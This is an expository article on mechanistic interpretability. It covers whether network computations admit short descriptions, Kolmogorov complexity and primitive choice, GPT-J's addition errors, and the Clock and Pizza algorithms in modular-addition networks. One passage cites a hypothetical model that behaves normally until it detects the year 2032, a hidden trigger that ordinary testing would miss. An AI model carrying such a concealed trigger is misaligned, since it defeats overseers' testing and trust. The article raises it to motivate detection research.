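# Network computations that resist short description in human symbolic terms

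## What it means for a network's computation to have a short description

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies the internal computations of trained neural networks. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines it as translating those computations into algorithms that people can understand, and repeats a common comparison with reverse-engineering a compiled computer program. The comparison is imperfect because a compiled program comes from readable source code that somebody wrote. A network's computation is determined by its weights, which are numbers that an automatic training procedure adjusted until the outputs were good. It is an open question whether any readable text corresponds to those weights.

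Sometimes researchers recover a compact algorithm. Often they instead find thousands of small rules, each implemented by a neuron that fires on a simple pattern in the inputs or the answer (a heuristic neuron), or they find numbers arranged along a helix in the network's internal space. Such findings could mean that no short program for the computation exists, or that one exists but needs building blocks that the researchers did not allow in their descriptions. Distinguishing these possibilities requires careful definitions of "short", "program" and "the computation".

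### Transformers and the experiments on them

A transformer, the usual type of language model, receives text as a sequence of tokens (words, word fragments or numbers) and gives every possible next token a score, its logit. At each token position the model holds a long list of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer reads from that list and adds to it:

$$h^{l} = h^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l}$$

Here $h^{l}$ is the stream after layer $l$, $a^{l}$ is the contribution of the layer's attention heads, and $m^{l}$ is the contribution of its MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention heads copy information from one token position to another. The MLP works on one position at a time and consists of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream, passes it through a fixed nonlinear function, and adds its own direction to the stream in proportion to the result. GPT-J, a 2021 model with 6 billion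 weights that recurs in research on arithmetic, has 28 layers, each with 16 attention heads and 16,384 neurons. When GPT-J completes "27+45=", the operands are at earlier positions and the answer has to appear at the last one, so attention heads must copy the operands there before later MLPs can add them.

One way to find out which parts of a model matter is activation patching, which replaces an internal value with the value from another input while the model runs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the Louvre prompt and saves an internal value, such as the output of one MLP. They then run the Colosseum prompt with the saved output in place of that MLP's own, and compare the logits of "Paris" and "Rome". If the "Paris" logit rises relative to the "Rome" logit,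 the MLP output carries information about which landmark the sentence names. The experiment gives no information about anything the two prompts share, such as being English sentences about places.

The direction of copying matters too. Suppose a component fires only when A and B are both right. Copying A from a working run into a failing run where B is also wrong changes nothing, so A looks irrelevant. Copying A from the failing run into the working one breaks the output, which shows that A is necessary, though not sufficient. A variant of patching inserts a value that a formula predicts, instead of one saved from another run. If the output then changes as it would with the real value, the formula has captured what the network uses.

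Ablation is a cruder method. The experimenter sets an internal value to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and checks what the network can no longer do. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) set all but about 1% of GPT-J's neurons to their averages and found that the model still completed 80% of addition prompts. The other 99% evidently contribute little to addition beyond their average values.

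Faithfulness is how much of the network's behaviour survives when only the described parts, or the description itself, do the work. The standard example comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, who studied sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", where the right continuation is "Mary". They attributed the behaviour to 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small, a small model from 2019. To score such a claim, one ablates everything else and computes

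$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{F_{\text{Mary}} - F_{\text{John}}}{M_{\text{Mary}} - M_{\text{John}}} \times 100\%$$

where $M$ stands for the logits of the full model and $F$ for those of the ablated one. If the full model puts "Mary" 4 units above "John" and the ablated model puts it 3 units above, the score is 75%.

This result depends partly on the test as well as on the 26 heads. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, varied details of the test, such as whether it ablated whole components or single connections between them, and the scores changed a great deal. Scores also depend on the choice of sentences. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests circuits built automatically from 5% of GPT-2's connections. One circuit derived from two-person sentences scored a poor 0.07 on such sentences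 and −0.62 on sentences with three people.

### Task, behaviour and mechanism

When a network adds two whole numbers from 0 to 99, at least three things might have a short description, and a short description of one may not describe the others.

The task is the function that a correct calculator computes. A table of this function has 10,000 entries. Each entry is one of 199 possible sums, which takes $\log_2 199 \approx 7.6$ bits to specify, so the table takes roughly 76,000 bits. The expression "a + b" specifies the same function in three symbols.

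The network's input-output behaviour is the list of answers it actually gives. Kantamneni and Tegmark put all 10,000 problems to three mid-sized models released between 2021 and 2024. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1-8B 98.0%. So "a + b" describes the task and does not describe GPT-J. A full account of GPT-J's behaviour has to cover 1,950 errors as well, and if those errors had no pattern, merely naming which prompts fail would cost

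$$\log_2 \binom{10000}{1950} \approx 7{,}100 \text{ bits.}$$

For Llama 3.1-8B, with 200 errors, the figure is about 1,400. (The accuracies are Kantamneni and Tegmark's. The bit counts, here and in the rest of the example, are this text's own arithmetic.)

The errors have a pattern, so specifying them takes fewer bits. All three models do worse when the operands are large. In a hypothetical case where GPT-J failed on 5% of the half of the table with smaller sums and on 34% of the other half, the overall error rate would still be 19.5%. Naming the failures would then take about 6,100 bits, 1,000 fewer than without the split, and the description would need only one extra line. The wrong answers are also regular. When GPT-J's wrong answer is a number, it is 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. Specifying such an answer takes about 3.5 bits on average, compared with 7.6 for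 an arbitrary wrong number.

When GPT-J adds two numbers and is off by ten, the error probably comes from the last stage of the computation. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the logits there rise and fall with a period of 10, so answers ten away from the right one also score highly. The wrong answers alone might suggest a mishandled carry, which is usually the cause when a person is off by ten. But if carrying were the problem, answers that are 10 too low should be especially common when the units digits add up to 10 or more, and they found no significant excess.

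The mechanism is the sequence of steps inside the network. Two networks that give identical answers could have completely different mechanisms, with one storing a table of sums and the other calculating each one. A compact mechanism can also produce messy behaviour if its internal numbers are imprecise and the rounding goes wrong in irregular places. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which requires only that the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, which requires that the intermediate values in the explanation closely match the model's activations layer by layer. They borrow the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it, and the physical implementation. Researchers know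 a neural network's implementation exactly, because it consists of the weights and the multiplications that use them, but they don't know the algorithm. At 16 bits per weight, GPT-J's weights take up nearly 100 billion bits, and they cover everything the model does, including addition.

### Programs and primitive sets

A program, in the sense used here, is a description that can be run to give the network's output or some quantity inside it. Its author builds it from a primitive set: the basic operations and data types that the description may use, such as "add", "look up", "compare" or "rotate by an angle". Description length is the number of bits or symbols the program takes, including the definitions of any primitives not already granted. (Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object, is the formal version of the idea.)

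The choice of primitives can greatly change the length of a description. If the set includes "add", the addition table can be described in three symbols. If it lacks "add" but includes decimal digits and "look up", a programmer can write column addition using a table of 100 digit sums at about 4.2 bits each (some 425 bits), plus a few instructions for the carry. Without digits, the programmer has to write out the full 76,000-bit table. Three researchers using these different vocabularies to describe the same perfect adder would disagree about whether it does something simple.

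A description can be short without being useful. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. They also argue that the best explanation of a network depends on the concepts the reader starts with, which is a reason to state the primitive set rather than assume it.

### The two readings

On the no-short-program reading, the network's computation has no short and accurate description in any vocabulary people could use. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue for something close to this in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Every attempt to summarise Go this way has failed, and any small set of rules leaves out much of the skill. They expect networks that recognise objects or use language to resemble Go, because the world these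 networks learn from is full of facts that don't follow from any principle. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, clowns hold them, and one in a famous song is red. A few pages of code can specify how a network learns, but the data it learns from has no comparably short description.

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) notes that the weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while a person can hold perhaps a paragraph in mind. It argues that if a paragraph could replace the weights, engineers could presumably have built a far smaller model in the first place. This argument is persuasive for whole models but weaker for single abilities, and a description can be longer than a paragraph and still be far shorter than a terabyte. Lillicrap and Kording themselves allow that good compact models should be possible where the world is simple.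 Arithmetic is therefore a useful test, because the task has a very short description. If a network's way of doing arithmetic has no short description, the complexity of the world can't be the reason.

The narrow-vocabulary reading holds that a short description exists but needs primitives that researchers had not offered. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) make a related argument about words in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. They concede that ordinary language could probably describe any concept a machine uses, but at length. Someone who lacked the word "house" would have to spell out the idea every time, and could not form "houseboat" or "courthouse". As evidence that people can learn unfamiliar machine concepts, they cite work in which researchers extracted chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters. This is encouraging, but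 a grandmaster who has learned a concept has not written a program that reproduces AlphaZero's internal steps. Hewitt and colleagues doubt that such exact low-level accounts are worth pursuing. The narrow-vocabulary reading makes a stronger claim than theirs, because it says the new vocabulary would yield a short description that can be run as a program.

Lillicrap and Kording also allow for this possibility. They imagine an "intermediate language" in which people could write a capable network directly, without training it, and say only that no one has such a language yet. This makes the no-short-program reading hard to establish by experiment, because a failed search doesn't rule out that a better vocabulary would have succeeded. One good program would establish the narrow-vocabulary reading for a given computation, but until someone finds one, that reading remains unproven.

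Many computations may fall in between, with a short core that accounts for most of the behaviour and a long unexplained residue. GPT-J's behaviour on addition fits this pattern, with three symbols for the core and thousands of bits for the errors. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that looks for mathematical explanations of what networks do, has proposed a way to measure both parts in bits. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* works through a logic circuit with 8 inputs that outputs TRUE on all 256 possible inputs. With no explanation, that result carries 256 bits of surprise, one for each case. Noticing that the last gate is an OR, which gives TRUE three times in four on random inputs, adds 1 bit of explanation and cuts the remaining surprise to about 106 bits. Noticing that the bottom half of the circuit is the exact negation of the top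 half brings the explanation to 23 bits and the remaining surprise to zero, since anything OR its own negation is true.

By this measure, a longer explanation is better when it removes more bits from the residue than it adds to the explanation. ARC counts a lookup table as a good enough explanation if the network has memorised unrelated facts and nothing shorter accounts for its answers.

### Checking networks by reading them

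People who want to understand a network's computation mostly want to predict failures that testing would miss. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) considers a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Random sampling of today's inputs would almost never reveal the failure, and he argues that methods which examine the model's internals have a better chance of finding it. Understanding the computation also has more ordinary uses. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, notes that some assessments legally require explainable decisions, and that AI predictions about DNA and proteins often give no biological insight because people cannot understand the patterns behind them.

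For safety uses, what a short description leaves out matters more than how much it leaves out. AI Frontiers objects that compression discards edge cases, where risks often arise. A program that reproduces 99% of a model's outputs would be a scientific success but could still omit the one behaviour an inspector was looking for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think the whole field of interpretability depends on a conjecture they call weak explanatory optimism, which holds that people can understand most of what matters in a network's behaviour. They offer no proof of it. If researchers only lack the right vocabulary, they can look for better primitives, but if no short program exists, inspectors will need methods that work without one, such as ARC's attempt to have algorithms find and use explanations too large for a person to read.

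## What theory can and cannot establish about short descriptions

Since the 1960s, mathematicians have studied how short a description of a string of bits can be, and whether anyone can know that no shorter description exists. Their results also apply to networks, because one can write any finite set of facts about a network as a string. For example, the string could contain GPT-J's answers to 10,000 addition problems, or the values of its neurons while it answers them.

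### Kolmogorov complexity and the choice of language

Take a programming language $U$ that is universal, meaning that it can express any computation. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $s$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints $s$ and halts:

$$K_U(s) = \min\{|p| : U(p) = s\}$$

A million zeros have low complexity because a one-line loop prints them. A million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity close to a million, because there are far fewer short programs than possible sequences of flips. Fewer than $2^{n-9}$ programs have $n-10$ bits or fewer, so fewer than one $n$-bit string in 500 has a program that saves ten bits. By the same argument, most conceivable network behaviours have no short program. But training doesn't pick behaviours at random, so little follows from this count about trained networks.

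The definition depends on $U$, and the invariance theorem limits how much. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) credits it to Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin, who found it independently between 1964 and 1966. For any two universal languages $U$ and $V$ there is a constant $c$ such that, for every string $s$,

$$|K_U(s) - K_V(s)| \le c$$

The proof uses an interpreter, which is a program in $U$ that runs programs written in $V$. Putting the interpreter in front of a $V$ program turns it into a $U$ program, so the shortest $U$ program is longer than the shortest $V$ program by at most the interpreter's length. The same holds in the other direction. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example of LISP and Python, where the constant may be large but stops mattering for long enough strings.

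The choice of machine matters a great deal for short strings. *LT^2C^2* (2013) calls it "a fundamental problem", and *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) notes that the constant bounding the difference in description length between machines can be arbitrarily large. Kolmogorov expected description lengths in reasonable languages to differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands.

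The choice of language hardly affects how far GPT-J as a whole compresses, because a few hundred bits are negligible beside the 100 billion bits of its weights. The choice matters more for a program for addition, where a language with "add" built in saves the 425-bit table of digit sums that column addition needs. We therefore can't tell from the theorem whether a network's method for one such task takes 50 bits or 450.

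The theorem also assumes that both languages are universal, but the primitive sets that interpretability researchers use often aren't. A vocabulary that allows only whole tables needs 76,000 bits for sums of numbers up to 99 and about 11 million bits for numbers up to 999, while column addition needs the same 425-bit table for both. The gap grows with the size of the numbers, and no constant bounds it. A restricted vocabulary can therefore make a simple computation look arbitrarily complicated, as in the narrow-vocabulary reading.

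### Proving that no short program exists

Anyone who finds a program that prints $s$ has proved an upper bound on the complexity of $s$, and others can check it by running the program. A lower bound is much harder to prove. Running every shorter program to confirm that none of them prints $s$ does not work in general, because some programs run forever and no general method can distinguish those from programs that are merely slow. As *Numerical Evaluation of Algorithmic Complexity for Short Strings* (2011) explains, no program can take an arbitrary string and return its complexity.

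In the 1970s Chaitin proved a stronger limit. For any consistent system of axioms and rules that can express basic facts about programs and whose proofs a computer can list, there is a number $L$ such that the system cannot prove $K(s) > L$ for any particular string $s$. Yet the inequality is true for all but finitely many strings.

To see why, suppose the system could prove that a particular string has a complexity above one million bits. A program could then list the system's proofs until it reached one of this kind, and print the string in question. It would have to contain the axioms, the rules and the number one million, but the number takes only about 20 bits. If the axioms and rules are reasonably compact, the program is far shorter than a million bits, yet it prints a string that supposedly has no program that short. So a consistent system contains no such proof.

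The standard axioms of mathematics and a program that checks proofs fit comfortably into a million bits. Ordinary mathematics therefore cannot prove that GPT-J has no million-bit description in a general-purpose language, although its weights take up about 100,000 times as much space. So the no-short-program reading, stated for every possible vocabulary, could be true of GPT-J without anyone being able to prove it, though this isn't evidence that a million-bit description exists.

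The limit disappears if the language has finitely many primitives, its programs have a maximum length, and all of them halt, because a computer can then try every program. *LT^2C^2* proposes a restricted "language of thought" whose complexity a computer can calculate. The number of programs can still make the search impractical. With 20 primitives there are about 10 trillion sequences of up to ten symbols, and a computer that checks a million a second needs about four months. Sequences of up to twelve symbols would take 400 times as long, more than a century. Numerical settings increase the number further, because "rotate by an angle", with the angle given to 10 bits, counts as 1,024 different primitives.

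A completed search that finds nothing proves that no description exists, but only for the primitives and lengths it covered. If someone proposes a new primitive, the question is open again. The same limit applies to the automated searches described in a later section.

### The cost of a new primitive

Adding a primitive can lengthen a description, because the description length includes the primitive's definition. Suppose a new primitive takes 400 bits to define and each use saves 50 bits compared with spelling the operation out. Using it $n$ times changes the description length by $400 - 50n$ bits. The description is 250 bits longer with three uses, the same length with eight, and 600 bits shorter with twenty. A larger set of primitives also slightly increases the number of bits needed for every symbol. Picking one primitive out of 20 takes 4.32 bits and picking one out of 21 takes 4.39,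 so a program of 100 symbols grows by 7 bits.

Having too few primitives can also make descriptions longer. *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) discusses the Sheffer stroke (↑), a logical connective that means "not both". All the usual connectives can be built from it, but "A or B" becomes "(A↑A)↑(B↑B)", and "A if and only if B" grows to 12 letters and 11 strokes. A separate definition of "if and only if" makes up for its own length by the second use.

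If the old vocabulary can express the 400-bit definition, it could already express the short description using 400 more bits. In that case, the researchers' vocabulary was expressive enough, but they hadn't thought of the definition. A blind search wouldn't have found it, since there are $2^{400}$ strings of that length. The narrow-vocabulary reading covers both this case and the one where the old primitives can't express the operation at all.

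One objection to adding new primitives is that they make short descriptions too easy to obtain. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) shows how to design a language that gives a chosen string $s$ a short description. The construction starts with a universal language and a long program that prints $s$, then changes the language so that one very short program triggers the long one. The new language is still universal and the invariance theorem still applies to it, but $s$ now has a tiny description. In the same way, someone could make "GPT-J" a primitive and describe the model perfectly in one symbol. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, acknowledge that if simplicity didn't matter, a network could serve as a causal model of itself.

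If a description's length includes the definitions of its terms, making "GPT-J" a primitive doesn't produce a short description of the network, because defining that primitive takes nearly 100 billion bits. But every description must leave some primitives undefined, and a critic can ask why "add" can be one of them when "GPT-J" can't. One answer is that readers already know what addition is. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accordingly measure description length relative to a background theory. However, familiarity can't be the only test, because it would exclude every new concept, including those the narrow-vocabulary reading requires.

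Reuse can justify adding an unfamiliar primitive to a description language. If "rotate by an angle" shortens the descriptions of many tasks in many networks, it soon removes more text than its definition adds, whereas a primitive that stands for all of GPT-J shortens only descriptions of GPT-J. Researchers rarely apply this test. Ayonrinde and Jaburi complain that work on circuits usually explains one task at a time, without valuing parts that several tasks share. They mention induction heads, attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text, as a part that models reuse for many tasks.

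To be a shortcut, a description must also take less computation than the network. Work on compact proofs, which turns explanations into guarantees about a network's accuracy, uses the amount of computation a proof requires as a measure of its simplicity.

The length of a description also depends on what one counts. If one counts the things it mentions, the name "GPT-J" describes an entire language model with a length of one. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's internal values as sums of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, have the same problem. Counting only the entries in use ignores the size of the dictionary, even though picking out an entry takes more bits when the dictionary is larger (20 bits for a million entries). According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, counting bits instead gave researchers a principled way to choose the dictionary's size and stopped features from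 splitting needlessly into narrower ones.

### Description length against permitted error

Few people demand a perfect description. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) defines an explanation as a function that approximates the model and that people can interpret, and notes that simpler functions tend to approximate it less well. The useful object is then a curve, which gives the length of the shortest program whose error stays within a limit $\epsilon$:

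$$K(\epsilon) = \min\{|p| : \text{error}(p) \le \epsilon\}$$

The curve never rises as the permitted error grows. The figures in the previous section give three points on it for GPT-J's addition, assuming that every wrong answer is a number and that there is no pattern in where the failures occur. These points are upper bounds, and they describe the model's answers rather than its mechanism.

| Errors left unexplained | Description | Approximate length |
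|---|---|---|
| 1,950 of 10,000 | "a + b" | 3 symbols |
| 975 of 10,000 | "a + b" and a list of half the errors | 8,000 bits |
| none | "a + b" and a list of all the errors | 14,000 bits |

Whether GPT-J's addition has a "short description" therefore depends on how precise the description must be. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a maxim that one can only interpret a network at a given scale of precision, and add that the interpreter also chooses the error measure.

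The curve of description length against error can be extremely steep near zero error. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) proves this for constructed cases. For any number $n$ and any error limit above zero, some system has an explanation within the limit that is more than $n$ bits shorter than the system's shortest exact description. For example, a system might follow a simple rule except on inputs that turn up once in a billion times, where its answers are arbitrary. An exact description has to list the arbitrary answers, but leaving them out barely changes the average error. The result doesn't establish how steep the curve is for trained networks, but it does show that a network with no short exact description may still have a short and very accurate one.

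There are two common ways to choose a point on the curve. The first, used in ARC's surprise accounting, is to minimise the combined length of the explanation and the corrections it needs. The second is to fix the permitted error in advance and then look for the shortest explanation within it. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) prefer the second in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*. They argue that it is possible for networks because the researcher, unlike a scientist with noisy data, can compare an explanation with the exact system.

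### Whether the case against whole networks applies to single tasks

Lillicrap and Kording contrast the code that defines and trains an image-recognition network, which takes fewer than 100 lines, with the trained network, which has millions of weights. They reported in 2019 that existing compression methods could not readily reduce such networks below about 100,000 parameters for ImageNet, a standard set of photographs to classify. Even the compressed networks were unreadable, including those for the much easier task of recognising handwritten digits.

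At 16 bits each, 100,000 numbers take up 1.6 million bits. This is an upper bound based on the compression methods of the time, and the failure to go lower doesn't prove that a shorter description is impossible. Lillicrap and Kording suggest that researchers might look for a proof that nobody can meaningfully understand such networks. Chaitin's theorem makes a proof that covers every vocabulary unlikely, but researchers could still prove something about a restricted vocabulary or about the limits of human readers.

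The more persuasive part of their argument, which uses the example of balloons, is that a network has to store facts about the world that can't be derived from any principle. They reject the analogy with a gas, which a physicist can summarise by its temperature and pressure, because the atoms of a gas are interchangeable, while each cell in a brain may be unique and carry traces of its whole history.

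This part of the argument fails for a network trained only on sums, because a short loop can generate all the training data. The training code, the loop and the random seed (the number that fixes the network's starting weights) together make a program that reproduces the trained network exactly, provided the computer repeats every rounding step. At 100 lines of 40 characters, the program would take 32,000 bits, not counting the software libraries it calls. Such a network therefore always has a fairly short description in Kolmogorov's sense. But the program works by training the network again, so whoever runs it ends up with the same unreadable weights. The no-short-program reading is interesting only if it means that no short description matches the network's own steps and runs without rebuilding the network.

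The length of a task's description depends more on whether its facts follow a rule than on how narrow the task is. Naming the capitals of 200 countries is a narrow task, but even someone who has both lists of names needs about 1,250 bits to match them up, ignoring a few giveaways such as Mexico City. Lillicrap and Kording's example of a simple domain is the vestibulo-ocular reflex, which keeps a person's gaze steady when the head moves. The reflex follows a rule, as does arithmetic.

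A network can do a simple task in a complicated way, because training doesn't necessarily find the weights that are easiest to describe. A language model also learns arithmetic alongside everything else in its training text, so its method may depend partly on which sums were common there. Lillicrap and Kording's argument makes it plausible that the details left over after describing the core of this method would need a long description, but it gives no reason to think that the core itself would.

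### Human understanding and the cost of interpretation

Queloz and Beckmann argue that people want their understanding in such compressed form because of four pressures. A person's mental model of a subject has to predict well, and it has to fit in memory and be easy to reason with. Other people need to see quickly whether someone understands the subject, so they know whom to trust, and teachers need to pass the model on. The last two pressures are social, and they favour a few principles that a person can state in conversation.

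Queloz and Beckmann expect neural networks trained only for accuracy, without social pressures, to arrive at what they call opaque understanding, which predicts well but is too complex to communicate. They also note a pressure toward simplicity, since simple models are less likely to mistake noise for a pattern. Their argument is philosophical and includes no measurements. It makes unreadable networks unsurprising but doesn't show that they are incompressible, because a computation that nobody designed to be read could still have a short program.

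A compression can also capture patterns that don't help predict new observations. Johannes Kepler reduced two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary records to three laws that could predict where the planets would be. A stenographer could have shortened the same records with abbreviations, but that would not have helped predict where Venus would go next. Similarly, a program that compresses a list of a network's answers might exploit patterns in the answers but fail to predict what happens when an experimenter patches an internal value.

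Gauderis and colleagues divide the length of an explanation in two. The representation cost is the number of bits needed to specify the network's parts and how they connect. The interpretation cost is the number of bits needed to relate what the parts do to concepts the reader already has. Their parsimony criterion applies when researchers rewrite a network into a form with a lower representation cost without changing what it computes. By this measure, the rewrite does not lengthen the explanation if and only if it saves at least as many bits of representation as it adds in interpretation. If a rewrite saves 1,000 bits but its new parts take 1,300 more bits to explain, the explanation becomes 300 bits longer.

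The criterion assumes that researchers assign meanings to the parts by the same rule before and after the rewrite. Gauderis and colleagues also prove that every rewrite with a lower representation cost passes the test, but the proof requires a coding scheme in which shorter representations are never harder to interpret, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. They motivate the scheme with weak explanatory optimism, Ayonrinde and Jaburi's unproven conjecture that people can understand most of what matters in a network. The theorem doesn't require the conjecture to be true, but someone still has to find a scheme that matches what readers find easy. To keep the wiring manageable, they use the result that efficiently computable functions break down into small parts whose number grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. That could still be far more parts than a person can read.

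They say that with such a scheme, if no successful rewrite existed, that would indicate that the parts have no simpler interpretation. In practice, researchers would know only that they had not found a successful rewrite, which is much weaker evidence.

Separating the two costs is useful even without the guarantee. On the narrow-vocabulary reading, a network's computation has a low representation cost, and its interpretation cost falls as people learn the right concepts. A high representation cost in every form would support the no-short-program reading. That reading concerns only vocabularies that people could use, so a compact set of parts that people could never learn to understand would also support it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call such parts alien concepts.

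## Small networks trained on modular addition

Modular addition is addition in which the total wraps around at a fixed number, the modulus. A twelve-hour clock has a modulus of 12, so five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock, or 10 + 5 = 3 (mod 12). Since 2023, several groups have reverse-engineered small networks trained on this task. The networks differ only slightly between studies, but the operations researchers use to describe them have changed a great deal. This makes modular addition a fairly controlled test of whether a better vocabulary gives a shorter description.

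### How the networks learn the task

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. The network reads two numbers and an equals sign, then scores each of the 113 possible answers. It has 4 attention heads, 512 neurons and, by a rough count, 226,000 weights. The full table of sums has 12,769 entries and takes about 87,000 bits to store. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the entries and tested it on the rest.

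The network soon got all the training sums right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose sharply to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. The improvement depended on weight decay, which shrinks the weights throughout training, or on a similar constraint. A general method for adding needs smaller weights than a memorised table, so weight decay favours the general method. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, note that grokking usually comes with a fall in the network's internal complexity, as measured by description length or similar quantities.

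### The Clock algorithm

The algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found represents each number as an angle. For a whole number $k$, called the frequency, the number $a$ gets the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The network stores the cosine and sine of this angle, and does the same for $b$. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the two angles, it then needs the cosine and sine of the combined angle $\alpha+\beta$, which follow from two school identities:

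$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

Finally, each candidate answer $c$ gets the score

$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \cos(\alpha+\beta)\cos(w_k c) + \sin(\alpha+\beta)\sin(w_k c)$$

which is highest when $c$ is the right answer. Wrapping around needs no separate step, because adding a full turn to an angle leaves its sine and cosine unchanged.

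On a clock face with 30° per hour, 10 is at 300° and 5 is at 150°. The cosine and sine are 0.5 and −0.866 for 10, and −0.866 and 0.5 for 5. The first identity gives −0.433 + 0.433 = 0 and the second gives 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. The angle with cosine 0 and sine 1 is 90°, which is three o'clock. The answer 3 scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9, opposite 3, scores −1.

On a single circle of 113 numbers, the right answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores 0.998, so a small error could reverse their order. The network avoids this by adding the scores from five frequencies, $k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If the five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer, 16 away from it, would score 2.6. An answer that is one too high would score about −2.

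Nanda and colleagues tested this account by altering the network. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the output greatly increased the loss (the measure of error that training reduces), while deleting everything except those five reduced the loss by 70%. They also found that ten directions in the MLP's output, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, contain the information the last step uses. When they removed those directions, the network did worse than random guessing.

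In a vocabulary that includes sines, cosines and multiplication, the program is a few lines of formulas plus a choice of 5 frequencies out of 56, which takes 22 bits to specify. The program's scores explain 95% of the variance in the network's scores. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 training passes, accuracy on unseen sums hardly moved, but the loss computed from the five frequencies alone was already falling, so the general method was forming before anyone could have detected it from the answers. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes grokking as the setting where researchers have most completely demonstrated this kind of tracking of a method as it forms.

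The account identifies the MLP's input and output but doesn't explain how the MLP multiplies sines and cosines. Its neurons use ReLU, which keeps a positive sum and turns a negative one into zero. This rule doesn't itself multiply one sine by another. Nanda and colleagues fitted a quadratic formula in sines and cosines to each neuron's output. The fit was good for 433 of the 512 neurons, and replacing those neurons' outputs with the formulas raised the loss by only 3%. But the formulas don't explain why the neurons together produce the right products.

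### The Pizza algorithm

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named the Clock algorithm and found that some networks use a different one. Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained networks to add modulo 59. Some had ordinary attention, which can help to multiply the inputs. Others had fixed attention, which weights every position equally and so can only add the two numbers' vectors.

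A network with fixed attention can still put the numbers on a circle, but what reaches the MLP is the midpoint between them, which lies inside the circle:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(E_a + E_b) = \cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

Here $E_a$ and $E_b$ are the points on the circle for $a$ and $b$. The midpoint lies in the direction of half the combined angle, or exactly opposite. Doubling its angle therefore gives the right answer in both cases, as in these pairs that add up to 3 on a clock face:

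| Pair | Distance of midpoint from centre | Direction of midpoint | Direction after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.97 | 45° | 90° |
| 0 and 3 | 0.71 | 45° | 90° |
| 9 and 6 | 0.71 | 225° | 90° |
| 10 and 5 | 0.26 | 225° | 90° |

Pairs of inputs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre of the disc, so each answer corresponds to two opposite slices, which is why the algorithm is called the "pizza" algorithm.

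Doubling an angle doesn't require multiplication. The expression $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is within 0.17 of $\cos 2t$ for every $t$, and two ReLU neurons can produce an absolute value, since $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$. Zhong and colleagues found more complicated versions of this trick in trained networks. The resulting score is

$$\left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

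The second factor is the Clock's score. The first factor makes the score weak when $a$ and $b$ are nearly opposite each other on the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the network cannot distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. Several circles with different frequencies help, because numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't on another. When Zhong and colleagues left a fixed-attention network only one of its circles, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three it got 91.4%. For a single circle, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the network's scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

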